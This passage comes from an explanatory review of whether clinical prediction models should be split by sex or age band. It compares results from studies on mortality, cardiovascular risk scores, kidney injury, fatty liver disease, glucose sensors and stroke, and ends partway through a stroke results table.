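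It is hard to decide which group is worst off, because log-loss depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If a model gave every patient the average risk for their age band, its loss would be about 0.17 at ages 75 to 90 and 0.04 at ages 18 to 30, only because deaths are more common in the older band. A method that targets the largest loss therefore keeps adding weight to the oldest patients, even if no model could predict their deaths any better. Pfohl and colleagues tested a version that subtracts this baseline from each group's loss. Among the robust methods, it did the least damage to predictions for younger patients, and a version that targeted the lowest AUROC did the most.

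They conclude that a hospital that wants better predictions for a particular group may need more patients from that group, or more informative measurements.

### Six datasets and three kinds of model

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether using group attributes leaves any group worse off than a blind model, which is part of the fair-use test. They tried three ways of using the attributes: one term for each attribute, one intercept for each combination of attributes, and separate models. They applied each to logistic regression, neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Before fitting, they equalized the outcome rates across groups so that a group would not seem worse off only because its outcome was rarer or more common.

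The table shows the change in test AUROC when separate models replaced a blind model of the same kind. The results for the worst and best groups are from logistic regression. Groups are based on sex and age in five datasets, and on HIV status and age in the SAPS II dataset, which is named after an intensive care severity score.

| Dataset | Patients listed | Logistic regression, overall | Worst group | Best group | Neural network, overall | Random forest, overall |
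|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 181 | −0.060 | −0.190 | +0.039 | +0.007 | +0.035 |
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | +0.053 | −0.005 | +0.119 | −0.095 | +0.055 |
| Death in cardiogenic shock, eICU | 1,341 | −0.007 | −0.104 | +0.096 | −0.051 | +0.032 |
| Death in cardiogenic shock, MIMIC-III | 5,289 | +0.017 | +0.006 | +0.053 | −0.009 | +0.023 |
| Death in intensive care, SAPS II | 7,797 | −0.001 | −0.246 | +0.017 | +0.565 | +0.002 |
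| Death in intensive care, MIMIC-III | 25,366 | +0.033 | +0.011 | +0.114 | +0.022 | +0.035 |

With logistic regression, separate models raised the overall AUROC in three datasets and lowered it in three. Changes within groups can be much larger than the overall change. In eICU patients with cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart cannot supply enough blood to the organs, the overall AUROC fell by only 0.007, but it rose by 0.096 in one group and fell by 0.104 in another. In the SAPS II data, the overall AUROC barely changed, but it fell by 0.246 in one group.

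Some of this spread is noise. A fifth of the eICU patients is about 268 people, or an average of 67 per group. Even if half of them died, which would give the most precise estimate, an AUROC of 0.76 would have a standard error of about 0.06 in each group. The paired difference might have a standard error of about 0.04. Changes of 0.10 are larger than that, but they are also the most extreme of the four.

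The neural network results deserve little weight. The gain of 0.565 in the SAPS II data arose because the blind network had an AUROC of 0.193, far worse than guessing. Its training had evidently failed. The random forest results are harder to explain, because separate forests beat the blind forest in all six datasets, and they also beat forests that could already split on the group attributes.

With logistic regression, separate models increased the overall expected calibration error in every dataset. The increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points in the two largest datasets to 6.3 points in the heart disease data. Overfitting in small groups would produce this pattern.

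Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that no technique avoids harm on every dataset and that the only reliable safeguard is to check for it. Their counts of significant violations are less trustworthy than this advice. For separate logistic regressions predicting death in MIMIC-III, their table lists six violations on AUROC, although AUROC rose in all six groups. This mismatch is consistent with their description of the test, in which the inequalities are reversed.

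### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is sharpest for death in MIMIC-III, where both teams followed the same published definition of the cohort:

| | Pfohl and colleagues | Suriyakumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparator | Aware global model | Blind global model |
| Groups | Six age bands, or two sexes | Three age bands crossed with sex |
| Models | Larger neural networks, including ones that read hourly measurements in sequence | Logistic regression, random forests, and neural networks with seven hidden units |
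| Outcome rates | As recorded (13.2% died) | Evened out across groups |
| Better design | Global, in each group | Separate, in each group |

Surprisingly little of the separate models' advantage came from comparing them with a regression that was blind to sex and age. The blind regression's AUROC was practically the same as that of the regressions with sex and age terms (0.848), while separate models reached 0.880. In five of the six datasets, adding these terms changed the AUROC by no more than 0.001. Evening out the outcome rates had already removed most of the difference in baseline risk that the terms capture. With the original rates, a regression with them would probably have had a larger advantage over a blind one.

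The model's flexibility matters more. Splitting raised the regression's score from 0.848 to 0.880, but Suriyakumar and colleagues' blind neural network reached 0.873 on the same task without splitting. A better single model thus achieved most of the gain that splitting had given the regression, though some of its improvement may have come from extra inputs, because their tables list 468 features for the network and 46 for the regression. Pfohl and colleagues' networks were far larger and also received sex and age, which left less for separate models to add.

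Larger groups should favour splitting, yet splitting did better in the smaller study, by Suriyakumar and colleagues, so group size cannot explain the difference. The smallest Stanford age band has 24,638 patients, more than any complete dataset in the smaller study except the MIMIC-III mortality data. The number of deaths limits the advantage of larger groups, because Pfohl and colleagues fitted each model to about half of the cohort, which left only about 85 deaths in the youngest band's training data. Small groups do help explain why the gains and losses reported by Suriyakumar and colleagues vary so much.

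Because the study evened out the outcome rates, its error rates and predicted risks don't apply directly to a hospital's patients. In the real cohort, 13.2% of patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would be wrong 13.2% of the time. The aware regression was wrong 23.6% of the time, about what an AUROC of 0.848 would produce if half the patients died. A model fitted to data with that many deaths greatly overestimates risk in ordinary patients, predicting about 42% for someone whose true risk is 10%. A hospital would have to recalibrate the model before using it, and the study does not show which design would then be better calibrated.

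The patient counts are also inconsistent. The results table lists 25,366 patients for the MIMIC-III mortality task, but the appendix describes a cohort of 21,139. The excess is almost exactly a fifth of the cohort, the share that the team held out for testing. The dialysis dataset described earlier has the same proportional excess, with 2,066 patients in the results and 1,722 in the appendix. The tables may simply count the test patients twice. But if the same patients appeared in both the training and test data, separate models would benefit most, because a model with fewer patients per coefficient fits each patient more closely.

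The gains in the youngest groups are a reason to take that possibility seriously. The cohort has 873 patients under 30, or about 440 of each sex. Under the more optimistic of Riley and colleagues' two suggested assumptions, an unpenalised regression with 46 predictors would need about 2,100 patients in each of these groups. A separate model fitted to 440 patients could still predict better than the shared model if the shared weights were badly wrong for young adults, but it is surprising that every group improved.

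The results of Pfohl and colleagues are the better guide for a hospital with a large database and a well-tuned model that already uses sex and age, and they suggest that splitting will seldom help. The results of Suriyakumar and colleagues are more relevant to a team using plain logistic regression. Such a team has reason to look for predictors whose effects differ by group, and to try interactions or a more flexible single model before splitting.

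### Later comparisons

In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested twelve fairness techniques, including separate models, with seven kinds of model. Their clinical task was predicting stroke within two years in 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, grouped by race and gender but not by age. They measured fairness partly by the equalized odds difference, which compares the groups' true-positive and false-positive rates and is zero when both match. Only 22.3% of runs with a single technique narrowed this gap, and on average the gap widened.

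None of the five single-technique runs that Souligne and colleagues highlight used separate models. Two of their six best combinations of techniques did, and both ranked patients less well than the corresponding model without any fairness technique. With boosted trees, the AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.781, while the equalized odds difference narrowed only from 0.360 to 0.346. With a support vector machine, the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.759. They report that the equalized odds difference narrowed by 0.362 in that case, but their starting and final figures, 0.174 and 0.138, give a reduction of only 0.036.

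These combinations included other techniques, so separate models may not have caused the whole loss. But small groups would be enough to cause a loss. The development data included 809 Black participants, about 400 of each gender. If 7% of them had a stroke, as in the development data overall, each model would have had 385 features but fewer than 30 strokes to learn from.

Other recent work starts from foundation models, which learn general patterns from many patients' records before being fitted to a particular outcome. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, compared six of these with ordinary regressions and boosted trees. Their 14 tasks covered death, readmission, long stays and 11 diseases, using records from Columbia University's medical center and MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston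 database. For each task, they measured performance gaps by sex, race and how often patients used healthcare, and ranked the six foundation models alongside the best of the regressions and boosted trees.

The pretrained models had smaller gaps than the ordinary models. Their average fairness ranks at Columbia were between 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 6.1 for the best ordinary model, and the results in MIMIC-IV were similar. But a small gap can mean that a model predicts equally badly for everyone. CORE-BEHRT, one of the pretrained models, came close to last on AUROC in both databases, with average ranks of 6.9 and 6.8 out of seven, but ranked well ahead of the ordinary models on fairness. Ranks also do not show how large the gaps were.

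The results for small samples are more useful to a hospital with a small stratum. Pretrained models had their largest AUROC advantage when few patients with known outcomes were available for training, except when the outcome was rare. In the same situation, they were less well calibrated than ordinary models. Jeanselme and colleagues did not test separate models or report results by age band, so their benchmark cannot show whether adapting a pretrained model to each stratum would work better than adapting it once for everyone.

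Several other studies report a single model's performance by sex and age. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (2025) reports that AUROCs were fairly stable by gender but fell gradually with age, both for death in hospital and for length of stay. *EHR2Path* (2025) reports similar results for women and men and somewhat more variation by age. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), the AUROC falls from 0.928 to 0.868 across the age bands as the share of cases with the outcome rises from 27% to 60%, although most of the confidence intervals overlap. Pretraining does not always help small groups. In *PiCME* (2025), a network trained directly on the outcomes had the highest AUROC in nearly every group, while a pretrained network had unstable results in under-represented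 groups.

A lower AUROC in older patients does not by itself justify a separate model for them. Pfohl and colleagues found the same decline after age 45 at Stanford, and separate models did not reverse it. A single model can also learn how risk varies with sex and age. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes Delphi-2M, a single model that predicts many diseases. Its predictions largely follow the recorded incidence for each sex and age. For some diseases, such as asthma, it adds little to those rates, so a hospital considering such a model should first compare it with a simple table of rates by sex and age.

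## Results of splitting by sex

Advocates of separate models for women and men usually start with biological differences. Jamalinia, Targher and colleagues (2026) summarize the evidence on fatty liver disease in *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*. Men tend to develop it younger than women, because they store more fat around their organs and become resistant to insulin sooner. Women lose this advantage after menopause, and once they have the disease they are more likely than men to progress to advanced scarring.

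Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, make a similar case for heart disease. Women with heart failure are older on average than men with it, and have a wider range of symptoms and a higher ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps. Troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is less sensitive in women, and the standard criteria miss one in five of their heart attacks. Straw and colleagues also reviewed 60 papers on machine learning for heart failure, and only three pointed out sex differences in performance. Women were consistently underrepresented in the datasets whose papers reported sex, and a global model fitted mostly to men will learn weights that mostly reflect men.

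These differences need different remedies. If men simply get a disease earlier, an interaction between sex and age can represent that. If troponin rises less in women, its weight has to differ by sex. If women's risk depends on something nobody recorded, such as complications in pregnancy, neither a women's model nor a global model can use it. The biological case is therefore strongest for letting some weights differ by sex, and it doesn't establish whether all of them should.

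### QRISK3 and PREVENT

Two of the best-known cardiovascular scores have separate equations for women and men. One is QRISK3, which predicts heart disease and stroke over ten years. In *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) used general practice records from people in England aged 25 to 84. They fitted one Cox model to 4.02 million women, of whom 160,549 developed cardiovascular disease, and another to 3.87 million men, of whom 203,016 did. The men's equation has one extra predictor, erectile dysfunction.

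The table shows some of the hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the factor by which a predictor multiplies the rate of new disease when the other predictors stay the same. For ratios that change with age, the table gives the value at the average age, about 43.

| Predictor | Women | Men | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | 5.66 | 3.47 | 0.3% of each sex |
| Atrial fibrillation | 4.94 | 2.44 | 0.4% of women, 0.5% of men |
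| Type 2 diabetes | 2.92 | 2.37 | 1.2% of women, 1.5% of men |
| Lupus | 2.15 | 1.55 | 0.1% of women, 0.01% of men |
| Deprivation, per 5 points | 1.47 | 1.18 | Everyone has a score |
| Early heart disease in a close relative | 1.58 | 1.72 | 12.0% of women, 9.3% of men |
| Cholesterol ratio, per unit | 1.17 | 1.19 | Everyone has a value |
| Systolic blood pressure, per 20 mmHg | 1.15 | 1.14 | Everyone has a value |

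The differences for type 1 diabetes and atrial fibrillation are much larger than chance would be likely to produce. Judging by the published confidence intervals, each is about seven standard errors on the log scale. Separate estimates are more accurate than a shared one when the true difference exceeds one standard error, so a shared weight would clearly be worse for these two conditions. The difference for lupus is less certain, at about 1.8 standard errors, because only 365 men had it. Separate weights for blood pressure would bring practically no gain.

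At ages 40 to 44, about 1.9 women and 4.0 men per 1,000 developed cardiovascular disease each year. (The published table gives rates ten times as high, which does not match its own counts.) Multiplying 1.9 and 4.0 by the hazard ratios for atrial fibrillation in each sex gives roughly 9 per 1,000 for women with the condition and 10 for men with it. Atrial fibrillation therefore almost eliminates women's lower risk, which an equation with one hazard ratio for both sexes would not show.

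Men's rate is about twice women's at ages 40 to 44 but only 1.2 times women's at ages 80 to 84, so the two sexes need different age curves.

However, the widest gaps are for conditions that very few people have, and the weights for blood pressure and cholesterol are nearly the same in both sexes. A single equation with interactions between sex and age, deprivation, diabetes and atrial fibrillation might therefore predict about as well as two separate equations. If it included interactions between sex and every predictor, and a separate baseline rate for each sex, it would give exactly the same predictions as the two Cox models. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues compared three sets of predictors but always used separate equations, so their results do not show how much splitting by sex improves predictions.

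The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations are also sex-specific. According to *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, they estimate ten-year risk at ages 30 to 79 and 30-year risk at ages 30 to 59. The basic inputs are age, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and treatment with blood pressure drugs or statins. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison* (Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the women's equation was derived from data on 1.84 million women and the men's from 1.44 million men, with about 53,000 events in each group. PREVENT's hazard ratios for diabetes, 2.39 in women and 2.18 in men, are closer together than QRISK3's.

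### How well the two scores predict for each sex

Kastrati and colleagues tested both scores on 170,613 women and 132,057 men in UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* gives recent figures for QRISK3 in UK patient records. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* reports on PREVENT in a Chinese cohort, and *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* reports on it in Americans but counts only cardiovascular deaths. The figures below are AUROCs for UK Biobank and C statistics for the other studies. The C statistic is similar to the AUROC but is used for outcomes that occur over time.

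| Score | Patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK3 | England | 0.862 | 0.848 |
| QRISK3 | Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland | 0.831 | 0.812 |
| QRISK3 | UK Biobank | 0.724 | 0.695 |
| PREVENT | UK Biobank | 0.743 | 0.687 |
| PREVENT | China | 0.737 | 0.685 |
| PREVENT | United States, deaths only | 0.904 | 0.873 |

Both scores rank risk more accurately among women than among men in every comparison. The UK Biobank figures are lower partly because its volunteers were 40 to 69 when they joined, so age helps less to separate high-risk from low-risk people than it does among QRISK3's patients. Kastrati and colleagues report confidence intervals of about ±0.0003 around their AUROCs, which can't be right, because about 3,160 women had events in the PREVENT analysis and that number implies roughly ±0.007. The gap between the sexes is far larger than even this wider interval.

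They also count women's lower Brier scores as better performance, but this measure falls when the outcome is rarer. Under QRISK3's definition of cardiovascular disease, giving everyone the average risk for their sex would produce a Brier score of 0.041 in women and 0.077 in men.

Separate equations may not explain why risk is ranked more accurately among women than among men, because Kartoun and colleagues found the same pattern with CHARGE-AF, a single formula that does not use sex as an input. Kastrati and colleagues suggest other causes, including stronger associations between some risk factors and disease in women, and more complete records for women. In QRISK3's data, 83% of women had a recorded blood pressure, compared with 68% of men.

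*Benchmarking survival machine learning models for 10-year cardiovascular disease risk prediction* reports that QRISK3 separates future cases from other patients more clearly in women than in men. It also reports that, despite this better separation, many of the women who later developed disease had low or moderate scores.

Separate equations for men and women can each be poorly calibrated in a new population. In the Chinese cohort, PREVENT underestimated risk by 29% in men and by about 3% in women. The Pooled Cohort Equations, also split by sex, overestimated it by 35% in men and 15% in women. A hospital that adopts either score should check calibration in each sex and may have to recalibrate each equation by a different amount.

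One practical advantage of a women's equation is that researchers can extend it without changing the men's. *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* uses QRISK3's women's equation as the benchmark for models that add pregnancy-related predictors. A single equation could include the same predictors, but it would have to give them a fixed value for every man.

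### Fatty liver disease: 446 patients

Jamalinia and colleagues tested separate training directly. Their patients were 182 men and 264 women whose doctors had referred them to a cardiology hospital for a heart scan, and 64% had fatty liver disease on ultrasound. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on everyone and then on each sex alone, holding out 30% of patients for testing. They reported the best of the eight for each group:

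| Patients | Best model | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Random forest | 0.769 | 0.694 to 0.843 |
| Men | Boosted trees | 0.793 | 0.680 to 0.904 |
| Women | Logistic regression | 0.681 | 0.582 to 0.781 |

They conclude that separate training improved predictions for men and left them inadequate for women. But the first row gives the global model's AUROC for women and men together, so it doesn't show how well that model predicted for either sex. If the test patients had the same mix of sexes in both experiments, only about 36% of the pairs of patients behind the 0.769 compare one woman with another. The global model could also have scored 0.681 among women if it ranked 82% of the remaining pairs correctly, so splitting may have made no difference for women.

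The men's gain of 0.024 is no more certain, because the men's test set contained 55 people, of whom about 18 did not have the disease. The researchers also used the test results to pick the best of eight models, which favours models that did well by chance. Each group ended up with a different kind of model, so the comparison mixes the effect of splitting with the effect of changing the method.

The best AUROC for predicting disease severity was 0.761 for everyone, 0.723 for men and 0.718 for women. The same objections apply to this comparison, but even as published it does not support splitting.

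Jamalinia and colleagues put more weight on which predictors were most important in the models. Sitting time ranked first among men, while waist size and body mass index ranked highest among women. They take this as evidence that the disease has different drivers in each sex. But they measured importance by the size of the coefficients for logistic regression and by the contribution to the splits for boosted trees, and two methods can rank the same predictors differently even in the same patients. Rankings from 127 men and 185 women would be unstable anyway. QRISK3's hazard ratios are much better evidence of differing effects, because they come from the same method in both sexes and have confidence intervals.

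The women's result supports another of the researchers' suggestions, that the data lacked information relevant to women. The women's model had a lower AUROC than the men's despite having more training patients, so a shortage of women is unlikely to explain the difference. The hospital had not collected information on pregnancies, breastfeeding, hormone treatment or age at first period, and the researchers used an age of 50 or over as a stand-in for menopause. If the missing information helps predict the outcome, predictions for women will be less accurate without it, whether or not the models are split by sex. The gap in AUROC between the sexes was only about 1.5 standard errors on the test patients, so it could be due to chance, although cross-validation gave a similar gap.

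### Heart disease: two public datasets

Straw and colleagues tried separate training on two public datasets and got opposite results. The first contains 299 people with heart failure, 105 of them women, and the task is to predict who will die. The second is larger, and the task is to identify coronary artery disease. They trained random forests with sex among the inputs, repeated each experiment 100 times and reported the average accuracy:

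| Training patients | Women, heart failure | Men, heart failure | Women, coronary disease | Men, coronary disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix of both sexes | 83.2% | 84.8% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
| Equal numbers of both sexes | 78.4% | 73.6% | 89.7% | 85.7% |
| Own sex only | 80.2% | 72.4% | 90.7% | 85.8% |

In the heart failure data, training on one sex gave lower accuracy for both sexes than training on the original mix. In the coronary data, it raised accuracy for women by five percentage points and left accuracy for men unchanged. The share of women with coronary disease whom the model missed fell from 24.9% to 4.0%. Straw and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to sample size, since the single-sex training sets had 136 patients in the heart failure data and 358 in the coronary data.

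Their own figures cast doubt on that explanation. The equal-numbers model for heart failure was trained on 272 patients, more than the 209 in the original mix, yet accuracy among men fell almost as far as with the men-only model. Something other than the amount of data must have changed between the first row and the other two.

The most likely explanation is synthetic patients. To balance the sexes, Straw and colleagues used SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by blending the records of similar real ones. The heart failure dataset has only 105 women, so a women-only training set of 136 must include artificial ones. Artificial women probably ended up in the test sets too. In the last two rows, the published accuracy for all patients is exactly midway between women's and men's, as it would be if half the test patients were women. In the first row, the accuracy for all patients is consistent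 with women making up about a third of the test patients in one dataset and a quarter in the other.

If the researchers balanced the data before setting test patients aside, some of the women's records in the test set were synthetic, made by blending records of women in the training set. That would make predictions for women look more accurate than they are.

Comparing the second and third rows avoids much of this problem, because both sets of models appear to have used the same kind of test set. In that comparison, training on patients of the same sex as those tested changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +1.8 percentage points, well within the spread between repeated runs. A single model trained on balanced data already achieved most of the five-point gain for women with coronary disease.

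### Same-sex training when the sample size is fixed

Splitting the data by sex trains each model on people who are more alike, but also on fewer of them, and one study of brain scans separates these two effects. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Brain Age for Alzheimer’s Risk*, Woods, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained random forests to estimate age from MRI measurements and medical data in 1,100 people without cognitive impairment. The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease tend to look older than their actual age, so the researchers scored each model by how well its estimates separated patients from healthy people, from 0 (no separation) to 1 (no overlap).

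| Training group | Score in women | Score in men |
|---|---|---|
| Own sex only (705 women or 395 men) | 0.789 | 0.779 |
| Both sexes, same total size | 0.766 | 0.756 |
| Both sexes, all 1,100 people | 0.816 | 0.783 |

The single-sex models did better when all models were trained on the same number of patients. But splitting a hospital's data by sex leaves fewer patients to train each model, and the model trained on everyone beat the single-sex models for both women and men. Woods and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the gain for men from using everyone's data was only 0.004. The result still shows how researchers can truthfully report that sex-specific training helps when a hospital would do better, or no worse, without it.

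### A kidney model trained mostly on men

The best-studied case of a model working less well for women involves acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that is common in hospital patients. In 2019, Google's DeepMind built a model that predicts it up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of more than 700,000 US veterans. About 94% of the veterans were men, and the model predicted 56.0% of episodes in men but 44.8% in women.

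The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes how Jie Cao and colleagues built a model similar to DeepMind's because the original was not public. Their model had 160 decision trees and was trained on 278,813 hospital stays at 118 veterans' hospitals. They tested it on veterans whose data had not been used in training and on patients at the University of Michigan, where half the stays were women's. They then extended it by training ten more trees on 33,077 Michigan stays.

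For kidney injury of any severity, the original model ranked Michigan's women and men about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.848 and 0.844. The larger gaps appeared for severe injury, in which creatinine, a waste product the kidneys normally clear, more than triples or reaches a very high level, or the patient needs dialysis:

| Test patients | Original, women | Original, men | Extended, women | Extended, men |
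|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.691 | 0.828 |
| Michigan | 0.763 | 0.827 | 0.855 | 0.886 |

The extra trees improved predictions for women at Michigan and halved the gap there. They also raised the AUROC for Michigan's men by 0.059, so adapting the model to a new hospital accounted for much of the benefit. Among veterans, the gap grew slightly.

The team then tested whether differences between the patients explained why the extended model did worse among female veterans than among Michigan's women. They drew a sample of 3,119 Michigan women that matched the female veterans in average age and in the proportions who were white, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. The model's AUROC in this sample was 0.856, the same as for Michigan's women in general, which suggests that these characteristics did not explain the gap.

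This rules out the simplest remedy, adding women from anywhere until the numbers are equal. It also makes the four matched characteristics an unlikely explanation for the gap. The university's article rules out both patient characteristics and low sample size as causes, but Cao claims only that patient characteristics were not the sole reason. Women with the same average age and rate of heart failure can still differ in why they are in hospital, which drugs they take and how ill they are.

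A shortage of data on female veterans may also be part of the explanation. Ten trees fitted to Michigan's patients could not add anything specific to female veterans to the model, so more data from these women might still help. The researchers favour differences in care as the explanation. For example, if doctors at veterans' hospitals ordered creatinine tests for women at different times or for different reasons, the same test history would mean something different there.

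Chance may also explain part of the gap. The veterans' data included only 94 women with severe kidney injury, and a fifth of the patients were in the test set, so the women's AUROC of 0.711 is based on only about 19 women with the condition. The published interval, 0.652 to 0.770, was calculated as if every six-hourly prediction were independent, although many came from the same patient. Allowing for that could roughly double the interval's width, extending its upper end to about 0.83, just below the men's 0.839. The gap at Michigan is much harder to attribute to chance because there were many more cases.

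Cao's team did not fit a separate model for women. Doing so would probably have been difficult, because the veterans' training data included about 60 women with severe injury and the model had 1,467 predictors. Extending a large model with local data was more realistic, and it worked when the local data came from the patients the model would be used for.

A single model can predict acute kidney injury with similar accuracy in women and men. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* reports that a single model for intensive care patients had an AUROC of about 0.82 to 0.84 in both sexes.

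### What accompanies a gain

Which studies favour splitting has more to do with how they compared the models than with how many patients they had. Pfohl and colleagues had more than 90,000 Stanford patients of each sex and found no improvement in ranking for either, while the aneurysm study had only 159 women and reported one of the largest gains. Pfohl and colleagues compared separate models with a global model that could use sex, and tested them on the same held-out patients. So did Markus, who found no gain in predicting dementia. The clearest reported gains come from studies that left sex out of the global model, tested the separate and global models on different patients, or added synthetic patients.

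Stratum size matters more for how much harm splitting can do. QRISK3's developers had 160,549 events among women and 203,016 among men, so they could estimate every weight separately for each sex with almost no loss of precision. Splitting was therefore safe even without proof that it was better. A team with 185 women in its training data would lose much more precision by splitting.

For splitting to help, predictors' effects also have to differ by sex, and the differences have to involve enough patients to matter. Doubling the weight of atrial fibrillation greatly changes the predicted risk for the 0.4% of women who have it but hardly changes the overall C statistic. A team can look for such differences before building anything by fitting the same regression separately to women and men and comparing the coefficients and their confidence intervals. If only a few coefficients differ, interaction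 terms with sex in a single model will capture the differences.

Poor data on women need a different remedy. If a women-only model still predicts badly despite having as many patients as the men's model, as in the fatty liver study, recording missing information, such as reproductive history, is more promising. If the women in the training data come from other hospitals, the kidney study suggests first collecting outcomes from local women and using them to adapt the model.

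## Results of splitting by age

Even sound models usually have a lower AUROC in older patients. This often leads teams to consider a separate model for that group, but separate models did not remove the difference in the Stanford study.

### Why the AUROC usually falls with age

*Machine learning prediction of survival in centenarians after age 100* (Mak, Yue and colleagues, 2025) followed 174,606 people aged 85 to 105 in Hong Kong's public hospital records. It used logistic regression to predict death and analysed each age band separately. The best model for this group used age, sex, the number of recent hospital stays, and blood levels of albumin and urea. Albumin tends to fall with inflammation and poor nutrition, and urea rises with kidney trouble and dehydration.

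| Age | Died within a year | AUROC, age and sex only | AUROC, with a comorbidity score added | AUROC, best model | AUROC, best model, death within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 to 89 | 7.9% | 0.585 | 0.693 | 0.745 | 0.701 |
| 90 to 94 | 13.3% | 0.572 | 0.649 | 0.717 | 0.688 |
| 95 to 99 | 20.4% | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.682 | 0.686 |
| 100 to 105 | 27.8% | 0.558 | 0.601 | 0.673 | 0.693 |

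For a calibrated model, the AUROC depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. If the log-odds follow normal curves with the same standard deviation σ among survivors and among those who died, then

AUROC = Φ(σ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.745 corresponds to a σ of 0.93 and one of 0.673 to a σ of 0.63. The best model's predictions were therefore about a third less spread out among the centenarians than among people in their late eighties. They could still be correct on average.

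Age is one reason for a narrow spread, because it separates patients poorly within an age band. Here, age and sex together gave an AUROC below 0.6. But the four bands are almost equally wide, so this explains little of the fall from one band to the next.

A diagnosis also becomes less useful for predicting death as it becomes more common among survivors. If a diagnosis multiplies the odds of death by four, a model using only that diagnosis has an AUROC of 0.67 when 30% of survivors have it and 0.57 when 80% do. In the Hong Kong data, adding a score based on 17 diseases to a model with age and sex raised the AUROC by 0.108 in the youngest age band but only 0.043 in the oldest.

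Among centenarians, the remaining variation in risk depends more on factors that hospital records rarely contain. Two centenarians can have the same albumin level even though one walks to the shops and the other cannot leave bed. Earlier studies had linked physical and mental functioning to survival after 100, but the Hong Kong records lacked direct measures of either. Training a model only on centenarians did not make up for the missing information. Mak and colleagues trained boosted trees on 6,803 centenarians with 82 predictors, and the AUROC for death within a year was 0.707 in held-out centenarians, compared with 0.704 for logistic regression.

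The decline is not a law. For death within five years, the AUROC hardly changed between the youngest and oldest bands.

### Glucose sensors: four models against one

Cinar and Maleshkova (2026), in *Impact of Age Specialized Models for Hypoglycemia Classification*, compared one neural network trained on everyone with four trained on separate age groups. They used glucose sensor readings taken every five minutes from about 2,500 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 2 to 87. The networks classified whether a person's glucose was already low or would become low in 5 to 15, 20 to 45 or 50 to 120 minutes. Both designs were tested on the same 40 people, ten from each age group. Glucose readings were the only input, so the network trained on everyone was not given people's ages.

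In the table, recall is the share of each class that the model identifies, and precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. PR-AUC summarizes the balance between the two across all thresholds. All three are averages over the four classes.

| Age | Recall, global | Recall, separate | Precision, global | Precision, separate | PR-AUC, global | PR-AUC, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
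| 0 to 13 | 0.767 | 0.785 | 0.754 | 0.739 | 0.794 | 0.793 |
| 14 to 20 | 0.828 | 0.820 | 0.801 | 0.784 | 0.854 | 0.845 |
| 21 to 44 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.759 | 0.743 | 0.799 | 0.788 |
| 45 and over | 0.790 | 0.784 | 0.774 | 0.766 | 0.817 | 0.813 |

The global model did as well as the age-specific models or better on every measure except recall in children. The children's model had 1.8 percentage points higher recall than the global model, but 1.6 points lower precision and the same PR-AUC. Cinar and Maleshkova suggest a specialized model for children where recall matters most, though a team could probably get a similar trade-off by changing the global model's thresholds. With ten children in the test and no confidence intervals, the difference between the models could also be chance.

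The researchers had good reason to expect the opposite result, because average glucose was 185 mg/dL in teenagers and 159 mg/dL in people aged 45 and over, and nearly all the differences between age groups were statistically significant. But these differences are in the inputs and don't change what a given reading implies. The half hour to two hours before a low seems to look much the same at any age.

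The test was easier than real use because it left out every period more than two hours before a low. It therefore doesn't show which design would give fewer false alarms on an ordinary day.

### Stroke: four models against one with an age term

In *Age Specific Models to Capture the Change in Risk Factor Contribution*, Hunter and Kelleher (2022) make the strongest published case for separate models by age band. They predicted ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery, within five years of a clinic visit in the Framingham Heart Study. They fitted one logistic regression to all ages, with age as a simple term, and four others to one age band each, without age as a predictor. All five models used sex, blood pressure, body mass index, smoking, diabetes and atrial fibrillation.

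The researchers checked calibration with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed numbers of strokes in groups of people with similar predicted risks. A low p-value is evidence of poor calibration.

| Age | Visits followed by a stroke | AUROC, single model | AUROC, band model | Calibration p-value, single model | Calibration p-value, band model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 106 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.00003 | 0.23 |
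| 50 to 59 | 277 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 60 to 69 | 586 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 70 and over | 1,145 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

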